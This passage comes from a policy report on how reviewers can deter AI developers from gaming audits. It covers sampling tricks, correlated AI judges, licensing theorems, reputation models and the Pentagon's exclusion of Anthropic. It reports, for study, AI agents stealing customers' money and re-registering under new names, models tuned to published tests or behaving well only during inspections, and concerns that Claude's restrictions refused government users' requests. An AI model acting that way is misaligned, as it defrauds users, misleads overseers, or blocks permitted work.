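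| Definitions: picks one favourable definition that adds 0.05 every time | 2.0 |
| Definitions: makes five estimates each round and reports the highest | 2.7 |
| Evidence: when the true figure is below 0.40, cuts the sample from 1,000 to 100 and adds 0.05 | Never |

The company can avoid detection by using a sample of 100 cases, because an error of 0.05 is within the margin for a sample that small, though not for one of 1,000. Inspecting every round would not help, since the company could use the small sample each time. When the auditor required at least 500 cases, it caught the company at the first inspection, but that rule would also flag an honest developer with too few users to reach 500.

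A company that knew the inspection dates escaped detection under all five policies, including one in which the auditor picked the dates at random but announced them. When the auditor kept the random dates secret, it caught a company that added 0.05 throughout in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds. It also always caught a company that tried to guess the dates, after an average of 2.1 rounds.

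Repeated inspections also produce false alarms. With four inspections at fixed intervals and the usual 5% error rate, the auditor flagged an honest company at least once in 16.5% of runs. A stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of inspections, cut this to 4%, but the company that reported the best of five estimates then lasted 4.2 rounds before being flagged, up from 2.7. This delay may be worth accepting in a voluntary scheme, because mistaken sanctions drive honest developers out.

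Burnat and Davidson did all of this in a synthetic test environment. They chose the sample sizes and the error of 0.05 so that the tricks would work, let the auditor learn the exact truth, and gave neither side anything to gain or lose. Their results show which inspection policies are vulnerable to which tricks, but not how often real companies use those tricks.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models audits of whether companies remove people's data from trained models on request, and finds that auditors get better value when they disclose their audits. This seems to count against secrecy, but the auditor in the model tells the company in advance how intensively it will inspect. A reviewer can publish the number of inspections a year and still keep the dates secret.

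### Several independent checks

A reviewer that can't find one good measure can combine several mediocre ones. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) derives a bound for AI agents reporting on their own work, and the argument applies equally to a developer's claims. If each check independently catches a false claim with probability s, the claim gets past K checks with probability (1 − s)^K. When s is 0.5, half of false claims pass one check, 12.5% pass three and about 3% pass five.

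Undetected false claims can therefore make up at most (1 − s)^K of a developer's claims, but they can be a larger share of the claims that pass. If 80 of 100 claims are false, three such checks let through 10 false claims and all 20 true ones, so a third of the accepted claims are false. Su also assumes that a developer caught making a false claim loses at least as much as it stood to gain.

The bound fails when the checks share a weakness. Suppose 30% of false claims would pass every check, perhaps because all the checks rely on the developer's own logs. Each check would still catch half of all false claims if it caught 71% of the rest.

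| Number of checks | False claims that pass if the checks are independent | False claims that pass if 30% fool every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 30.1% |

Shared weaknesses are a particular danger when the checks are AI models. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they gave about as much information as two independent judges. Nine independent checks that each caught half of all false claims would let through 0.2% of them, while two would let through 25%. These figures are only a rough guide to auditing a developer, which is a different task. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong,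 they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

Adding correlated checks can do harm. Suppose each check wrongly flags 5% of honest developers, independently of the others, and the reviewer sanctions anyone who fails a single check, as the auditor does in Lin and colleagues' model. Three checks would wrongly sanction 14% of honest developers, and seven would wrongly sanction 30%. If 30% of false claims fool every check, seven checks still catch only 70% of cheats, which is 2.3 times the rate for honest developers. With the costs and gains in the earlier example, a fine can both deter cheats and keep honest developers participating only if cheats are at least 2.6 times as likely to be sanctioned, so no fine would do both here.

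A reviewer does better with a few checks that would fail for different reasons, such as its own tests, staff interviews and customers' incident reports. A developer that falsifies its logs may fool everyone who reads them, but its customers will still notice when the product goes wrong.

### Turning test results into a licence

Regulators can give developers a reason to pass these checks by licensing only those that do. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes separate minimum standards for properties such as human control, accuracy and auditability, so that a good result on one can't make up for a poor result on another. It also requires logs or similar evidence for every score. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a checklist of this kind usually can't give every developer the right incentive.

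In one model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the developer can earn, up to a cap, based on its test results. The regulator wants every developer that meets the standard to expect to earn more than the fee from at least one licence, and every other developer to expect to earn no more than the fee from any of them. Developers then have a financial reason to enter only if they meet the standard, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the rules.

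In the simplest licence, a developer earns the full capped amount if it passes a test and nothing if it fails. If the fee is €15 million and the cap is €250 million, a developer that violates the rules breaks even with a 6% chance of passing (15/250). A test that wrongly passed 10% of bad models would give such a developer an average profit of €10 million. With the same fee in a market worth €1.5 billion, the regulator could tolerate an error rate of only 1%. It could raise the fee instead, but that would keep out small companies.

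A test can also be too strict. In a simulation with a fee equal to 15% of the market's value, Singh and colleagues found that so few compliant developers passed the strictest tests that the fee wasn't worth paying for any compliant developer.

Their main theorem says that a menu with the right incentives exists only if any random mixture of failing models also fails and the set of failing results includes its own boundary. Suppose a model must refuse more than 70% of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 70% about biology. Model A refuses 50% of the hacking requests and 95% of the biology requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 72.5% in each field and meets both standards without improving either model.

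Under any licence, the mixture's expected earnings lie halfway between those of A and B. So if neither A nor B can expect to recover the fee, the mixture can't either, even though it meets the standard. If the regulator adds a licence that is profitable for the mixture, it must also be profitable for A or B.

A regulator can fail all such mixtures, but it would then also turn away a developer whose single model refuses 72.5% in each field, because the test results look the same. It could instead replace the checklist with an average. If the average refusal rate had to exceed 80%, A, B and their mixture would all fail. But a model that refused 65% of hacking requests and 99% of biology requests would pass, which separate standards are meant to prevent. For the most dangerous abilities, turning away some borderline developers seems the lesser harm.

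Singh and colleagues tested their licences on a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water, so a model can learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. They compared an ordinary model with one trained to do well on the unusual cases. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the better model's licence rose to the cap as test results accumulated, while the ordinary model never recovered its fee. The demonstration was small and used image classifiers, and no regulator has yet tried the licences on a frontier developer.

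The theorem assumes that developers know how their models will perform on the test, care only about average profit and act independently of each other. It also assumes that the regulator can limit what a developer earns according to its test results, which the EU and California currently have no power to do. Singh and colleagues suggest penalties instead. Their practical method also assumes that the test results are a fair sample of how the model behaves, which would be false if a developer were honest only during inspections. A licence based on test results gives no reward for finding failures outside the test, so the multitask problem remains.

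### Signs of gaming

One sign of manipulation is a gap between what a developer claims and what a reviewer can verify. Su recommends checking a small random sample of claims with a stronger method, such as a human expert or a test that a computer can run. Suppose a developer reports fixing 200 safety faults, and the reviewer checks 40 of the fixes and finds that 30 work. The gap is 25 percentage points, although with such a small sample the true figure could be from about 12 to 38. A gap may come from honest mistakes, but one that widens after the reviewer ties payment to the claim is more suspicious. Su also suggests measuring the gap separately for each source of evidence, because some sources may be easier to manipulate than others.

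Another sign is a score that rises only on published tests. If a new model scores 90% on a published test where the older model scored 70%, but both score about 70% on a secret test of the same kind, the developer has probably trained the new model for the published test. The reviewer needs the older model's score on both tests, because the secret test may be harder, and enough questions to rule out chance. Running a secret test on the developer's servers may reveal the questions, so the reviewer should keep replacing them.

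In regular reports, the reviewer can look for samples that shrink when results get worse and for figures that improve only in inspection months. A developer may have a good reason to change a definition, but the reviewer can check the effect by asking for last year's figure under the new definition and this year's under the old one. If performance improves only when the definition changes, the improvement probably isn't real.

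## Using reputation as an incentive

A reviewer that cannot fine an AI developer or keep it out of a market can still publish what it finds. Customers, investors and job applicants may then treat the developer differently, which gives it a reason to be careful even though nobody has promised it a reward. Economists call this motive "career concerns" because they first studied it in managers who work hard now to earn a better salary later.

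### The career-concerns model

The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that firms often don't need to tie managers' pay to results, because a manager who does badly becomes less attractive to other employers. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modeled this argument and found that it holds only under narrow conditions.

Applied to an AI developer that receives a published safety score for each new model, it works as follows:

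1. The score is the sum of the developer's ability (how safe its models tend to be, given its staff and methods), the effort it put into this model, and luck.
2. Nobody knows the ability exactly, including the developer. Everyone starts from the same estimate.
3. Customers see the score, subtract the effort they expect the developer to have made, and revise their estimate of its ability.
4. For the next model, they pay according to the new estimate.

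Customers should not put full weight on one score, because part of it is luck. The right weight depends on precision, which is one divided by the variance:

Weight on a new score = h_noise / (h_ability + h_noise)

Here h_noise is the precision of a single score and h_ability is the precision of what customers already know. One more unit of effort raises the score by one unit and the next period's revenue by this weight. If effort a costs a²/2, the last unit costs a, so a developer that counts only the next period's revenue chooses

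a = discount factor × h_noise / (h_ability + h_noise)

The efficient effort is 1, because each unit is worth 1 to customers. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal precisions, the developer chooses only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Customers can work out that the developer will choose an effort of 0.45 and subtract it before they judge its ability, so on average the effort doesn't improve their opinion. The developer still has to make the effort to keep their opinion from falling, which Holmstrom compares to a rat race. If it made none, customers would go on subtracting 0.45 and their estimate of its ability would fall by 0.225. The developer would lose revenue worth about 0.20 today and save only 0.10 in effort costs.

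After eight more scores, customers' estimate of the developer's ability is nine times as precise as a single score. They therefore give the next score a weight of 0.1, and the developer's effort falls to 0.09.

These figures leave out revenue after the next period. A good score also helps in later periods, although its influence fades as new scores arrive. Holmstrom's formula for this case started its sum one period too early, so the last column below uses the correction in Heinsalu (2018), *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*.

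| Scores already published | Effort if only the next period's revenue counts | Effort if all later revenue counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.56 |

The values in both columns fall as a developer's record grows, so reputation motivates newcomers more than established developers. A developer that looks far ahead at first works harder than is efficient, as Holmstrom thinks many young people do. A start-up that may run out of money within a year is probably closer to the first column, where newcomers do too little.

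The motive lasts longer if ability keeps changing, because old scores then go out of date. In Holmstrom's model, effort settles at a steady level if ability changes randomly every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, that level is 0.46 if the variance of the change is 1% of the variance of the luck in a score, 0.71 if it is 10%, and 0.85 if the two are equal. Fama's conclusion is correct if ability changes in this way, the developer doesn't mind risk, and it values future revenue as much as present revenue, because effort then settles at exactly 1.

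### Scorecards for AI developers

A public scorecard that grades AI developers on safety gives customers the kind of information Holmstrom's model depends on. Holmstrom was writing about managers, though, so applying the model to AI developers is an inference.

More accurate scores should make a new developer more careful. If better testing halved the variance that luck adds to a score, a newcomer's effort would rise from 0.45 to 0.60 when only the next period counts. But customers would also learn the developer's ability sooner, so its effort would fall faster. After eight of the more accurate scores, effort would be 0.095, almost the same as after eight of the less accurate ones.

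Scorecards therefore need to keep providing new information about well-known developers. A frontier developer's ability probably changes between models, as staff leave and training methods change, and a scorecard can capture this by grading each model separately. If it published only an average of the last five grades, one careless release would lower the published grade by a fifth as much.

Holmstrom also concludes that explicit incentives matter less early in a career. This is an argument for aiming fines and audits mainly at established AI developers, as California does by placing heavier duties on large companies. A newcomer that expects to fail soon is an exception. With a discount factor of 0.5, its effort in the first column would be only 0.25, and it may also have too little money for a fine to deter it.

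Customers also reward a reputation only for things they are willing to pay for, and they would probably pay little for protection against catastrophes. If they paid for a tenth of the public value of preventing catastrophes, a new developer's effort on prevention would fall from 0.45 to 0.045. Holmstrom makes a related point about students, who work hard for good grades to impress employers, even if the work itself produces nothing of value. A scorecard could similarly lead a developer to waste effort on work that only raises its score.

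Concern for its reputation can also lead a developer to avoid testing. Suppose customers think there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful, and an independent test passes 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones. A pass raises their estimate to 75%, and a fail lowers it to 12.5%. The developer has a 60% chance of passing, so the average estimate after the test is still 50%. A developer that dislikes risk would therefore rather not take the test. A more accurate test would deter it more, because the two possible estimates would be further apart.

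Holmstrom derived this result for managers who choose investments, and found that they prefer projects where failure could be somebody else's fault. He also noted that a manager who knows he is better than people think will take risks to prove it. Similarly, a developer with an undeserved bad reputation has a reason to volunteer for tests. Reviewers could strengthen that reason by publishing the names of developers that declined, so that customers treat a refusal as a bad sign.

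### Publishing decisions as well as outcomes

A scorecard that reports more about what a developer did can backfire if the developer wants to look competent. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that information about the consequences of a decision helps, but information about the decision itself can lead people to ignore what they know and do what a competent person would be expected to do.

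In his example, an expert must choose between two actions. The same setup applies to a safety team that must say whether a new model has a serious flaw. In this version, half of all new models have one, and half of all teams are good. A good team always notices a flaw, but raises a false alarm over half of the models that have none. A weak team guesses. No team knows whether it is good, and each wants outsiders to think it is.

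Suppose outsiders learn only whether the team was right. They put the chance that the team is good at 60% if it was right and 40% if it was wrong, so each team reports what it really thinks and is right 62.5% of the time.

Now suppose outsiders also learn what the team said. If every team were honest, they would judge it like this:

| What the team said | Chance that it is good if the model has a flaw | Chance that it is good if the model has no flaw |
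|---|---|---|
| There is a flaw | 67% | 50% |
| There is no flaw | 0% | 50% |

Reporting a flaw never makes a team look worse than reporting none, and it sometimes makes the team look much better. Teams therefore all report a flaw, whatever they believe. They are then right only half the time, and outsiders can no longer tell good teams from weak ones.

This happens because almost all the evidence of a team's ability comes from one kind of verdict. If good teams also recognised a flawless model at least 75% of the time, Prat's condition for honest reporting would hold even with the verdicts published. Publishing them would then be useful, because it would tell outsiders more about each team without changing how the team behaves. Publishing verdicts is therefore riskiest where everyone agrees on what an expert would say.

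A scorecard that gives points for running a standard list of tests could put pressure on AI developers to conform. A safety team might have private reasons to think an unfamiliar danger matters more for its new model, but it would look more professional if it ran the usual tests. Few outsiders would know if the team later turned out to be right about the danger.

Prat also found that publishing decisions is safer when people can see the consequences. People are tempted to conform mainly because nobody finds out when they are wrong. This is a problem for catastrophic risks, since a careless developer may release several models without causing a disaster. Outsiders see the results of everyday failures, such as a model giving bad medical advice, much sooner.

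In Prat's model, the expert doesn't choose how hard to work, so the model leaves out the carelessness that a reviewer usually worries about. A reviewer that never saw the test logs could not tell two months of testing from four days. A compromise is to let the reviewer read the logs in confidence and publish the developer's decisions later, when their results are clearer. Prat points out that more than thirty countries with open-government codes allow similar short-term secrecy. Sweden's law, the oldest of these, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the government has carried it out.

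Some evidence from investment fits Prat's theory. He cites Lakonishok and colleagues (1992), who found that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds, although professional investors monitor pension funds. Those investors discuss strategy with the fund managers, while people who buy mutual funds mostly look at yearly returns. The two kinds of fund also differ in other ways, so this is weak support.

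### Names that are cheap to replace

Holmstrom's newcomers work hard because a good name will benefit them for years. That incentive fails if they can abandon a bad name and start again. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem on the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They found that people can still cooperate to a large degree if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from those with established reputations. That treatment also burdens honest newcomers.

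In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model the same problem for AI agents that sell services and handle customers' money. On some blockchain systems, anyone can register a new agent without showing who controls it. In each period of the model, the agent can provide its service and earn a fee, or steal part of the money it is handling and lose its reputation. A better reputation brings in more business, which makes the reputation worth more but also gives the agent more to steal.

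In their baseline, an agent earns a fee of 6% of the money it handles, and an agent that steals can take 70% of that money. If the most trusted agent handles €1 million in each period, restarting costs €50,000 and a new name attracts only €10,000 of business. They derived a formula for the case where reputations change very slowly unless the agent steals. The first two rows below apply it to the baseline, and the others change the terms for a restart.

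| Discount factor | Business under a new name | Cost of restarting | Value of staying honest | Value of the best plan that begins with theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | €10,000 | €50,000 | €1.20 million | €0.66 million |
| 0.90 | €10,000 | €50,000 | €0.60 million | €0.66 million |
| 0.95 | €150,000 | €50,000 | €1.20 million | €1.70 million |
| 0.95 | €150,000 | €100,000 | €1.20 million | €0.77 million |

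In the first row, the agent does better by staying honest because restarting would lose it a huge amount of business. In the second, it cares less about the future, so theft pays slightly better. An agent that handled only €300,000 would stay honest even at the second row's discount factor, because it would have less to steal and restarting would cost it just as much. Customers should therefore worry most about the agents they trust with the most money.

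In the third row, a new name quickly attracts 15% as much business as the best one. The agent's best plan is to steal, change its name and steal again in every period, so reputation no longer restrains it. Doubling the cost of restarting makes honesty more profitable again. A registration fee could raise the cost, as could a rule that ties each agent to a person or company with a verified identity.

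A deposit that the agent loses if it steals also helps. In the second row, a deposit of 10% of the money handled would make honesty worth €570,000 and theft €555,000, if tying up the deposit cost the agent 3% of its value each period. But Gatta and colleagues found that a larger deposit makes growth less profitable, which gives honest agents less reason to improve their service.

They also found that forcing an agent to start over with no record after a theft is usually a stronger deterrent than letting it keep its old name with a worse rating, because its long history still helps it win customers. The deterrent is weaker when starting over is quick and easy.

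The largest AI developers, with thousands of employees and billions in sales, cannot escape a bad reputation by reappearing under another name. Some smaller ones could, such as a company that adapts somebody else's model and sells it under its own brand. Larger developers can still retire a model with a bad record and release a similar one under a new name, but this helps them less if a scorecard records results by company as well as by model.

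Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, note that AI models already gain reputations from benchmark scores and word of mouth, although the scores are often poor guides to performance in real jobs. They expect an AI agent's record in actual work to matter more. An agent can do many jobs at once, so customers might learn its ability within days. In Holmstrom's model, the agent would then lose its motive to impress them much sooner than a human worker would, unless the agent kept changing.

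### Workplace safety press releases

One of the best tests of publicity as a sanction comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about violations with penalties of $40,000 or more. OSHA publicized only bad cases, which Johnson (2022) suggests makes the news more noticeable and makes other employers worry about their own reputations.

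*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) measured how publicizing a facility's penalties affects other workplaces nearby. It compared facilities with penalties just above $40,000 to those just below, which are much like them except that OSHA publicized only the first group. According to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020), a press release cut violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres by 73%. The reduction was about 36% within ten kilometres and around 30% within fifty.

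Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Injuries fell as well, which makes it less likely that employers just got better at hiding violations. The American Economic Association compares the effect of press releases with other research, in which an ordinary inspection led to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same facility.

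Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. That would make publicity less effective where workers have little power or never hear the news. The American Economic Association says the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the effect in future.

Publicity also made it more likely that OSHA would catch other offenders. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used the same cutoff and found that employee tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry. The rise was larger when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme or when newspapers covered it. The extra tips led to more inspections and more detected violations. Some of what looks like concern for reputation may therefore be fear of getting caught, though the data don't show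 how much.

The extra inspections also make the effect harder to measure, because OSHA records violations only at the workplaces it inspects. Johnson's *Online Appendix* deals with this problem formally. Inspectors will find more violations if tips send them to worse workplaces, so this bias may well hide some of the improvement.

Like these employers, frontier AI developers compete for a small group of specialists, who follow the news about each other's employers and can leave. A press release about one developer might therefore worry the rest, wherever they are. Developers would probably learn less from it about the risk of detection than a small factory would, because there are few developers and their incidents already make international news. A reviewer could copy OSHA's fixed threshold by promising to publish every finding above a stated level of severity. Developers would then know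 in advance which findings would be published, and would find it harder to argue that the reviewer had singled them out.

### Audits and elections in Brazil

Brazil's anti-corruption programme is a test of what happens when the public can punish an agent directly. Since 2003 the federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks in each municipality, and the government publishes the report online. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

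Ferraz and Finan (2008) found that when an audit came before an election, voters rewarded mayors with good reports and punished those with bad ones. In 2011, they found much more corruption among second-term mayors, who could not stand again, than among mayors who could. This fits the career-concerns model, in which a reputation is worth having only if somebody will reward it later. Second-term mayors also differ in experience and have won an extra election, so the comparison is less reliable than one based on random assignment.

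*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with ones that had been audited before, which was possible because the audit lottery picked some more than once. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited group. An audit in a neighbouring municipality also reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media, where the mayor was more likely to hear about it. Audits had no effect on mismanagement.

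The average municipality received 15 million reais a year from the federal government, and auditors found that about 30% of the funds they checked had been misused. Avis and colleagues estimated that the programme, including its effect on neighbouring municipalities, cut corruption by about 567,000 reais a year in each municipality. That was nearly 4% of the transfers, so most of the corruption remained.

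They then estimated a model to find out why mayors had changed. Fear of legal and other costs outside elections explained 72% of the reduction. They found less support for the idea that voters had replaced bad mayors or that other mayors had feared losing elections. An audit made later legal action 20% more likely. Their definition of these costs includes damage to a mayor's reputation, so the 72% figure does not separate the effect of legal action from that of public disgrace. The results do suggest that publishing a report works better when prosecutors can act on it.

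Concern about re-election still mattered. In simulations, a 10% increase in the chance of an audit cut corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. Telling every municipality about its neighbours' audits had only a modest effect, because some mayors would learn that audits were rarer than they had thought. A scorecard could weaken deterrence in the same way if it showed developers how rarely reviewers look closely at anyone.

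Like a first-term mayor who can seek re-election, a developer has more reason to protect its reputation when it has a large contract or a share sale ahead of it than when its customers are tied in and it needs no new money. Reviewers could time their publications to come out before such contracts and sales. But the effect may not last. Avis and colleagues cite Bobonis, Camara Fuertes and Schwabe (2015), who found that corruption in Puerto Rico fell when audit reports came out just before an election, but that the improvement had faded by later audits. Puerto Rico's politicians could predict when the audits would come, while Brazil's depended on a lottery. A scorecard that comes out in the same month every year could produce a similar short-lived improvement, which is another reason to keep inspection dates secret.

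## Making a threat of exclusion credible

Exclusion can shut a developer out of a whole market at once, whereas a bad reputation drives customers away one at a time. The threat works only if the developer believes the reviewer will carry it out.

### The repeated-dealing condition

Suppose a developer earns a profit π in a market every year. In any year it can cheat for an extra one-off gain g, for example by releasing a model before finishing the tests. The reviewer detects cheating with probability p and then excludes the developer permanently, starting the following year. The discount factor δ is the value today of one euro next year. It is about 0.9 for a company that discounts future money by 5% a year and sees a 5% chance each year that the market will disappear for other reasons.

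If the developer keeps its place in the market, its future profits are worth, today,

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ / (1 − δ)

Cheating puts these profits at risk with probability p, so the developer complies if

g ≤ δpπ / (1 − δ)

A developer that plans to cheat every year faces exactly the same condition.

If π is €10 million, δ is 0.9 and p is 0.3, the future profits are worth €90 million and the threat deters any gain up to €27 million. A reviewer that relied on fines would need to charge €90 million to deter as much. The next table starts from these values and changes one assumption at a time until the last row.

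| Assumption | Largest gain that the threat deters (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 27 |
| The reviewer excludes only one in five of the cheats it catches | 5.4 |
| The market supplies only 15% of the developer's profits | About 4 |
| The developer is racing for a decisive prize (δ = 0.5) | 3 |
| The exclusion lasts only one year | 2.7 |
| The reviewer also excludes 6% of honest developers by mistake each year | 14 |
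| One in five, 15% of profits and δ = 0.5 together | 0.09 |

Mistakes weaken the threat because an honest developer that may lose the market anyway has less reason to stay honest.

A developer might have a discount factor of 0.5 if it thinks that whoever first builds some future model will dominate the industry. Ordinary profits a few years from now matter little to such a developer. Even a reviewer that caught every cheat could deter only cheating that gains the developer up to €10 million, and the prize probably makes cheating worth much more than that. If lawsuits delay an exclusion by two years, the threshold falls from €27 million to about €22 million for the patient developer, and from €3 million to €0.75 million for the one that is racing.

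### Threats that hurt the reviewer

Exclusion also hurts the people who use the product, and the reviewer may be one of them. Suppose a health ministry relies on a developer's model and would have to spend €50 million to replace it. If the ministry carries out a threat to exclude the model, other developers will take its future threats seriously, which saves it €4 million a year from next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those savings are worth €36 million today, so the ministry would rather back down. Developers can do the same calculation, so they will ignore the threat.

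The ministry could keep a second supplier ready. If that lowered the switching cost to €20 million, the threat would become credible without any change in the law. This is a good reason to pay for a second contract even when one developer's model is clearly better.

The ministry could also start with a smaller step, such as suspending new purchases. Suppose a suspension takes away a fifth of the developer's profits from the market and costs the ministry €10 million. The ministry would carry it out as long as its credibility was worth more than about €1.1 million a year. If the suspension always follows a violation and lasts as long as a ban would, it deters violations that gain the developer up to €5.4 million, as much as a total ban imposed one time in five.

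Small steps are also easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong, and they leave the developer with something to lose. Once a reviewer permanently excludes a company, that company has no reason to improve, so the exclusion can influence only other companies that are watching. Small steps can fail if a developer finds each one tolerable and carries on as before, so the reviewer has to move to the next step when nothing changes.

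### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The best-documented exclusion of an AI developer began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

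That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that today's models are too unreliable to run weapons without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. The department held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military decisions.

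On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and every other federal agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as too dangerous to use and the other treats it as essential. Lin later took the contradiction as a sign that the department did not really fear sabotage.

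Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but expected the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. On 4 March the company received formal letters that relied on two laws. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

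The two courts came to opposite conclusions. In March, Lin had suspended the San Francisco designation and both February orders, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The department's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the department's systems. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the morning of 4 March to say they were "very close" to a deal. She wrote that the department could choose its own suppliers but could not punish one for its opinions.

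On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The majority also noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted. Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority saw a danger that an overly constrained model might shut down and make a military operation fail.

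Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50% to 100% and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had already switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end.

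Outsiders cannot easily check the figure of billions. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, though it might have grown faster without the label. The dispute also brought some publicity. Claude topped Apple's chart of free US apps the day after the February announcements, according to LightSource.

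These figures help explain why the threat failed. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue at its mid-2026 rate, so losing the contract alone gave the company almost no financial reason to give in. Hegseth's order to contractors threatened far more, because so many large companies sell something to the military, but it went beyond what the law allowed. The government's lawyers conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, and Lin blocked the order.

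Anthropic has not given up either limit. On the day of the announcements, it said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that no punishment would change its position. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for the tone of a leaked internal message and offered to supply Claude at nominal cost during the changeover, but kept both limits.

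It is also unclear whether giving in would have helped. The department's lawyers later said the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have prevented the designation. A company has no reason to comply with a threat if it will be punished either way. But Hegseth's ultimatum had implied that Anthropic could avoid punishment by complying, and Lin thought it plausible that the department would have quietly signed a deal after punishing Anthropic in public.

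Excluding Anthropic was also difficult for the Pentagon. It gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and it used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. Competition among developers made it practical for the Pentagon to threaten exclusion anyway. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had no other frontier supplier.

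The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. The company had gone public the day before, at a value of almost $2 trillion.

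In this dispute the customer used exclusion to make a developer loosen its safety restrictions. A government that can shut out a careless developer can usually also shut out one it finds too careful. Anyone who designs such a power should therefore specify the permitted grounds in advance, limit how far the exclusion reaches and let a court review it quickly. The law in the San Francisco case had some of these protections. It required the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure would do, and Lin saw nothing in the record about which measures the department had considered. But she issued her final ruling almost six months after the designation, and without her earlier injunction the wider ban would have done most of its damage by then.

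### The June export order

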